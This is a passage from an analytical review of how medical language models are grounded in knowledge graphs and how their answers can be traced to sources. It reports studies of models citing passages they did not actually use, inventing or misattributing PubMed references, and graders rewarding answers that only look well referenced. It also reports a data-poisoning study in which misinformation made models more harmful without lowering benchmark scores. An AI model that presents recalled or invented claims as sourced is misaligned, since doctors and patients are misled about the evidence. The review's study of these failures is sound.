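The test has 405 questions that experts wrote from a cancer knowledge graph, such as which cancers diethylstilbestrol can treat. GPT-4 scored each answer by how closely its meaning matched the reference answer.

| Model | Source of facts | GPT-4's score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Code-Llama 13B | None (closed-book) | 24.7 |
| Taiyi, a biomedical model | None (closed-book) | 40.6 |
| Code-Llama 13B | Graph, simple lookup | 46.6 |
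| Code-Llama 13B | Graph, KG-GPT (an earlier method) | 68.2 |
| Code-Llama 13B | Graph, KGT | 92.4 |

The paper describes this as a significant reduction in factual errors, but the score mainly shows that KGT finds what is in its graph, because the reference answers came from the same graph. GPT-4 gave each answer a single score for closeness of meaning, and an answer can lose points by leaving out a drug or by inventing one. The evaluation had no separate count of fabrications and no separate score for declining to answer.

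The paper also compares the sequence of words in each answer with the reference, which gives a hint about fabrications. The closed-book answers of Taiyi and Code-Llama recovered about the same share of the reference wording (15.4% and 14.8%), but 39.6% of Taiyi's wording matched the reference, compared with 12.3% of Code-Llama's. Taiyi, the biomedical model, apparently added much less that didn't belong. Its answers may just have been shorter, though, and the two models differ in much more than medical training.

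KGT also fails if the user misspells a drug's name by one letter, because it looks for an exact match. The paper doesn't report what the model answers in these cases, which are the most important ones for fabrication.

### Restricting the model to the graph's facts

A stricter approach prevents the model from writing any triple in its reasoning path that the graph doesn't contain. *lasigeBioTM* (Lopes, Conceição and colleagues, 2025) tried this in the 2025 round of BioASQ with Mistral 7B and Monarch, a public graph of genes, diseases and symptoms. Software finds the entities in the question, collects the part of the graph around them and stores every permitted path as a tree of tokens. Once the model starts a reasoning path, the software sets the probability of every token outside the tree to zero.

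The results for questions with expert-chosen passages were mixed. On yes-or-no questions, the restricted system beat the same model without a graph by 86.4% to 77.3% in the third batch and by 84.6% to 80.8% in the fourth. Judging by the percentages, those batches had 22 and 26 such questions, so it led by two answers in the third and one in the fourth. On questions asking for a name, it did worse than the model without a graph in the third batch (15% to 30%) and better in the fourth (50% to 40.9%). A version that added medical vocabularies to the graph did much worse, getting only one name right out of 22 in the fourth batch. Lopes and colleagues attribute this to the vocabularies' single relation, "is a", which left the model few useful paths to follow.

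BioASQ's scoring counted correct answers, not fabrications, so the experiment doesn't show whether the restriction reduced fabrications. The design also limits what the restriction can prevent, because the software controls only the reasoning path and the model writes its final answer freely. If the graph lacks the needed fact, the model still has to choose among the permitted paths, so it may produce a true triple that is irrelevant to the question. Some outputs also gave only a path instead of an answer, such as one linking the drug blinatumomab to a type of leukaemia by the relation "targets".

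True triples can also lead to an untested claim. In one of KGT's demonstrations, the graph showed that propranolol treats haemangiomas (benign growths of blood vessels) and that carteolol blocks the same receptor as propranolol. KGT suggested carteolol as a possible treatment. Feng, Zhou and colleagues present this as a hypothesis for research. Without that label, the same suggestion in an answer to a patient would be a hallucination under the definition used here.

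### False training text and screening finished answers

Kalai and colleagues' theorem assumes error-free training text, but medical text on the web contains many errors. Their preprint cites evidence that models repeat errors from their training data, including *Medical large language models are vulnerable to data-poisoning attacks* (Alber, Yang and colleagues, *Nature Medicine*, 2025). Alber and colleagues found that models trained on text containing a small amount of medical misinformation gave more harmful answers but did as well as clean models on the usual medical benchmarks. Continued pretraining on unchecked web pages could therefore add errors without lowering benchmark scores.

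The same study tested a safeguard that checks the model's finished answer against a biomedical knowledge graph. Software extracts the medical claims, looks up each one in the graph and flags those it can't find. This caught most of the harmful content. The check needs no access to the model's weights and doesn't depend on how the model learned its facts, so it works with both retrained models and models that use retrieval.

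Screening a model's claims against a knowledge graph can flag true claims as errors, because the graph may simply lack the matching triple. In a hypothetical case, a model makes 1,000 claims, of which 950 are true, and the graph holds 80% of the true ones. The screen would flag 190 true claims. If it also caught 45 of the 50 false ones, only 19% of its flags would point to a real error, and a doctor might soon stop reading them. Such gaps in the graph are likely for new findings. Errors in matching names to nodes, which were common in the older tools that Zeng and colleagues checked, would add more false alarms. And since plain triples leave out doses, the screen could pass "aspirin prevents heart attacks" but not check the dose.

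If a system retrieves from a graph and then screens its answers against the same graph, a wrong or outdated triple would shape the answer and then be used to confirm it. Screening against a second graph built from other sources would catch some of these errors.

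## Can a reader trace an answer to its source?

If a chat assistant tells a 55-year-old that taking aspirin is a decision to make with a doctor, and links to the Task Force's 2022 statement, the reader can open the link and check that it supports the advice. But the reader can't tell whether the model got the advice from that page or recalled it from its weights and added the link afterwards. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls a citation correct if the source supports the statement, and faithful if the source also helped cause the model to write it. For example, a model can recall from its weights that the capital of Germany is Berlin, then find and cite a document that agrees, and the result looks exactly like an answer taken from the document.

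When advice changes, replacing the cited page will change an answer that came from that page, but a model that answered from its weights may keep giving the old advice while citing a page that now contradicts it.

Some products add links without presenting them as the model's sources. When *Artificial intelligence–powered chatbots for oral anticancer drug patient information* assessed Google's Gemini, the chatbot gave no sources, but users could have Google Search find and link to similar content, which was not necessarily where the answer came from.

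### The ibudilast path

Klila and colleagues illustrate their UMLS retrieval with the BioASQ question "Is ibudilast effective for multiple sclerosis?" LLaMA 3 answered "no" closed-book. With the retrieved path in its prompt, it answered "yes", the correct answer on the test.

> ibudilast → CTRP Terminology → multiple sclerosis

CTRP Terminology is a list of terms. The relations on the two links, "subset includes concept" and "concept in subset", mean that the drug and the disease both appear on the list. The path contains nothing about patients, trials or results.

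Every pair of terms on the list is connected in the same way. A list of 1,000 terms would contain 499,500 pairs, and some of them would link a drug to a disease it can't treat or makes worse. The graph would hold the same kind of path even for a question whose answer is "no".

Klila and colleagues present the path as an example of explainability. A reader can inspect it, which the closed-book answer did not allow, and will find no evidence that the drug works. But an interface that displayed only "Source: UMLS" would hide this lack of evidence, and a yes-or-no benchmark counts the answer as a success for the graph.

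The model probably used the path, since its answer changed when the path appeared. But the researchers report no test with an irrelevant path, such as one from ibudilast to another disease on the list, so any mention of the drug might have been enough to change the answer.

### Edges that carry their evidence

An edge supporting the ibudilast answer would have to record the trial, its date, the patients and the outcome measured, because "effective" could mean fewer relapses or slower progression of disability. Wu, Liu and colleagues, in their report on the meeting of graph builders, recommend that every assertion carry its source, the method of extraction and the type of evidence. They add that readers can trace a graph's statements in principle, but not always in practice.

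In *The Provenance Gap in Clinical AI*, Ahmed, Dusanic and colleagues (2026) built a graph of this kind, HEG-TKG, for six rare neuromuscular diseases. Its edges come from curated references and 4,512 PubMed records, and each has a PubMed number and a grade. An edge is gold if a curated reference and a separate extraction from the literature agree, silver if several documents or extraction models agree, and bronze if one model found the claim in one source. The grades correspond to high, moderate and low certainty on GRADE, a standard scale for medical evidence. For Duchenne muscular dystrophy, the graph has a gold edge for a characteristic difficulty in standing up at age three to five and a bronze edge for the loss of walking at around 11.

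Of the edges the system retrieved for 36 clinical scenarios, 89.2% were graded bronze and 2.2% gold, so a reader who trusted only gold edges would have to discard almost all of them. The "temporal" in the graph's name refers to patients' ages and the course of disease, not to when a finding was published. A reader can find the publication date by looking up the PubMed number, but the grades don't show whether advice has been superseded.

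Ahmed and colleagues had GPT-4.1 write answers using the graph, plain text from much the same sources, or neither. With the graph, 37% of claims carried a PubMed number that a reader could look up, compared with none in the other two conditions. They conclude that traceability requires graph structure, but the plain text came without PubMed numbers, so the model had none to copy. The experiment shows the value of attaching an identifier to each fact, which a text retriever can also do.

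They also count the other 63% of claims as traceable, because the software stores every edge it gave the model. It stores an average of 181 edges per scenario, so finding the one behind a particular sentence would be slow.

GPT-4.1 also checked 200 claims against the abstracts they cited. The paper's summary reports 99% agreement, which counts every claim that the abstract did not contradict. The abstracts directly supported only 53% of the claims. For most of the others, the abstract covered the right topic but did not state the claim. The full papers, which GPT-4.1 did not read, may support some of these.

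### How often do citations support the text beside them?

In *An Automated Framework for Assessing How Well LLMs Cite Relevant Medical References*, Wu, Wu and colleagues (2025) used SourceCheckup to test seven models on 800 medical questions. They found that 50% to 90% of responses were not fully supported by the sources they cited. For GPT-4o with web search, about 30% of individual statements were unsupported.

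The 2024 preprint *How well do LLMs cite relevant medical references?* describes the method as applied to five older models. GPT-4 wrote questions from pages of the Mayo Clinic, UpToDate and a Reddit forum where people ask doctors for advice. It then split each model's answer into statements and checked each statement against every source the answer cited. A statement passed if at least one source supported it, and an answer passed if all its statements passed. On 284 statement-source pairs, GPT-4's judgments matched the majority view of three doctors 88% of the time, slightly more often than the doctors agreed with each other.

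GPT-4 with web search produced working links 99% of the time, but only 54% of its answers passed. More than 20% of its answers gave no source, which accounts for nearly half of the failures. About 80% of answers to questions from Mayo Clinic pages passed, compared with about 30% for questions from Reddit. Patients' own questions are presumably closer to the Reddit ones.

In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) ran a stricter test on 14 newer models. They gave the models sections of four American heart and diabetes guidelines and 222 questions that those guidelines answer, and told them to attach a word-for-word quotation to every clinical claim. Software checked whether each quotation was in the cited section, and a language model judged whether it covered the whole claim. Two of the researchers labelled 70 cases and mostly agreed with the language model's judgments.

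The table shows results for seven of the models, as percentages of all their claims. The last column also counts claims whose missing support the judge found elsewhere in the sections the model had read.

| Model | Has a genuine quotation | Quotation supports the whole claim | Supported somewhere in the sections read |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 mini | 99.1 | 78.3 | 92.8 |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.3 | 75.6 | 92.7 |
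| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 100.0 | 73.5 | 92.2 |
| DeepSeek-V4 Pro | 97.6 | 72.0 | 92.3 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 98.0 | 37.1 | 85.1 |
| Kimi K3 | 97.9 | 33.1 | 88.4 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 36.3 | 13.2 | 29.3 |

Most models can now quote accurately, but they often quote too little. In one answer, Claude Opus 5 advised clinicians to counsel a pregnant patient about taking 81 mg of aspirin a day, starting at 12 weeks, to lower her risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. Its quotation gave the drug, dose and purpose, but not the 12-week start. Most shortfalls were like this, with one detail missing from the quotation. Most models improved when the prompt told them that quotations must cover every point.

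These conditions were favourable because the guidelines contained the answers and every model used the same retrieval step. The study also measured only whether the sources supported the answers, not whether the advice was current. One of its four guidelines is the heart associations' 2019 advice on prevention, so a model could quote it exactly to support aspirin advice that the Task Force has since rejected.

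Automated graders can miss bad citations. Ahmed and colleagues asked three language models to rate, from 1 to 5, how verifiable the answers in their experiment were. The answers written with the graph averaged 4.59 and those written from memory 4.34. When they gave the same graders a report on which PubMed numbers were real and relevant, the scores became 4.65 and 1.38. Without that report, the graders seem to have rated answers on whether they looked well referenced.

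### Did the model use the source it cites?

A direct way to test whether an answer comes from its source is to change the source and see whether the answer changes too. In *Cited but Unused*, Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026) had six open models answer general-knowledge questions from retrieved passages, then replaced a value, typically a year, with a false one throughout the passages and asked again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original had used its memory.

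Between 1.2% and 15.7% of the answers came from memory, depending on the model. Among Qwen models, the rate rose from 1.2% with 0.5 billion parameters to 13.3% with 14 billion. The four largest models cited passages for 89% to 100% of their answers from memory, about as often as for their other answers, so a citation did not show that the model had used the passage.

The rate depends on how implausible the false year is. For one Qwen model, it was 4.6% when the year was off by two to five years and 16.3% when it was off by more than a century. The test may also miss some use of memory. The passage and the model's memory usually agree, so the model could rely on either. Even a model that answers with the false year might have used its memory if the passage had been unchanged.

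Abbas and colleagues also tried automatic checkers that judge whether a passage supports a claim. The checkers did no better than chance at telling remembered answers from the others. Part of this failure looks like a weakness of the checkers, because the altered passages gave a different year from the answer, which a careful human would notice. In normal use there is no such mismatch, so even a perfect check of support could not show where the answer came from.

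Another test checks whether a model's citation can be moved to a different passage without changing the facts. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, copied four words from a model's answer into a passage it had not cited, then asked again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker and cited an article about him. When they added four words to the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, the model cited that summary instead.

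On one set of Wikipedia questions, 52 of 371 citations (14%) moved to the doctored passage, compared with 2.9% on a set drawn from web pages. Three models trained by reinforcement learning to search and answer correctly did no better than the model they started from, which is unsurprising because their training rewarded only the final answer.

Wallat and colleagues, who devised this test, reported that up to 57% of citations were unfaithful. Khan and Bhuyan point out that the earlier study had no control without pasted words. In one version of the test, the words go into a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. Rates in that version reached 79% to 90%, but the model had cited all of those passages before any pasting, so the rates don't measure the effect of pasting.

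None of these experiments used medical questions or triples. The closest is a small test in which Ahmed and colleagues put 15 false statements into the evidence from their graph. GPT-4.1 gave the correct answer anyway in 12 cases, hedged in one and repeated the falsehood in two. One of the repeated falsehoods was that corticosteroids, a standard treatment for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, are harmful in that disease.

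The researchers treat the 12 as a safety net, but they suggest that GPT-4.1 often answers from its training, whatever the graph contains. If so, some of the correct answers that cite true edges may not depend on those edges either.

### References recalled from memory

A closed-book model has no retrieved source to cite, so any reference it gives comes from its weights. Ahmed and colleagues told three models to support every claim with a PubMed ID and looked up each ID.

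| Model | PubMed numbers given | Relevant paper | Real paper in an unrelated field | No such paper |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 577 | 15.3% | 78.9% | 5.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 415 | 11.8% | 79.8% | 8.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 163 | 10.4% | 82.8% | 6.7% |

The share of real but unrelated papers is high because PubMed numbers its records more or less in sequence, so most invented numbers of the right length belong to some paper. A doctor who checks only that the link works could therefore trust a citation that doesn't support the answer.

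*Evaluating the Citation Accuracy of ChatGPT-5* (Bernstein, Bol and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar problem in older models, which often invented or misattributed references when asked about orthopaedic guidelines. A correctly remembered reference can also be out of date. PMC-LLaMA and BioMistral, for example, named Cochrane reviews but gave superseded verdicts.

Some published biomedical papers now cite references that don't exist. CIDRAP's *Review uncovers rising rate of fake references in published biomedical papers* reports that the fakes were specific to the topic, correctly formatted and credited to real researchers. Continued pretraining on such papers would teach a model the fake references along with the real ones.

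### Searching the training text

If developers publish a model's training text, software can search it for the words of an answer. *OLMoTrace* (2025) describes a tool that does this for the open OLMo models in about 4.5 seconds per answer. The tool finds the longest stretches of the answer that occur word for word in the training text and links each to documents that contain it.

Most short phrases occur somewhere, so such tools keep the unusual ones. *LLMs Can Leak Training Data But Do They Want To?* (2026) gives the scoring rule for a similar program:

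> score = f(t₁) × f(t₂) × … × f(tₖ)

Here f is the share of the training text that a token makes up, and a lower score means a more distinctive phrase. A phrase of four common tokens, each making up 1% of the text, scores 10⁻⁸. Replacing one of them with a drug name that makes up a ten-millionth of the text lowers the score to 10⁻¹³.

If the model's sentence about aspirin appeared word for word in health columns from 2017, a reader would have good reason to suspect stale advice. But a match shows only that the words were available to learn from. The model may have learned the advice from other documents that word it differently, which an exact search would miss. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) shows the same problem in computer code, where renaming the variables broke the matches into short fragments and the true source no longer ranked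 first.

The decisive part of an answer may have no useful match. When *One Model, Many Morals* (2025) traced the moral judgments of a 32-billion-parameter OLMo model, 86% of the matching text was in the model's reasoning and about 1% was in the decision. A one-word "yes" about ibudilast would match almost every document in the collection, so the match would not identify a source.

Few developers publish their training text. A hospital that continued pretraining someone else's model could search the text it had added, but not the original text. Finding no match for an answer would therefore not show that the model made it up.

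### Estimating which documents mattered

Other methods try to estimate cause instead of matching words. According to *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), they ask how a model's output would change if developers removed a training document or gave it more or less weight. Retraining without each document in turn would answer this, but the cost is prohibitive. Influence functions approximate the result with calculus:

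> change in loss on the answer, without document z ≈ (1/n) × g(answer)ᵀ H⁻¹ g(z)

Here n is the number of training documents, and g lists how much the loss on a text responds to a small change in each weight. H describes how those responses change as the weights change. It has a row and a column for every weight, so for a model with eight billion weights it has 64 billion billion entries, and researchers have to approximate it too. Roughly, a document scores high if training on it moves the weights in a direction that also makes the answer more likely.

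In *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026) look for the training documents behind an answer. They train the model briefly towards the answer and away from it, then check which documents it predicts better or worse as a result. They report better results than earlier methods but still call the general task an open problem.

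A high score can also mislead. *Under the Influence* (2026) warns that a document may score well because it shares some other feature with the question, and that earlier evaluations on pretraining text did not check for this. A Task Force statement about statins, for example, might score high for the aspirin advice only because the phrasing is similar.

Repetition also makes answers harder to trace. *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* tests attribution methods on invented facts, so the researchers know exactly which documents taught each one. The methods performed worse when several documents stated the same fact and when the collection included distracting documents. Stale advice is therefore likely to be hard to trace, since it probably persists because so many documents repeat it. If thousands of pages recommend aspirin at 55, removing any one of them would barely change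 the model's answer, so no single page is the source.

Developers who store each update as a separate LoRA add-on can run a cruder test by asking the same question with the add-on loaded and unloaded. If the answer changes, the update was responsible, but the test doesn't identify which document in the update caused the change.
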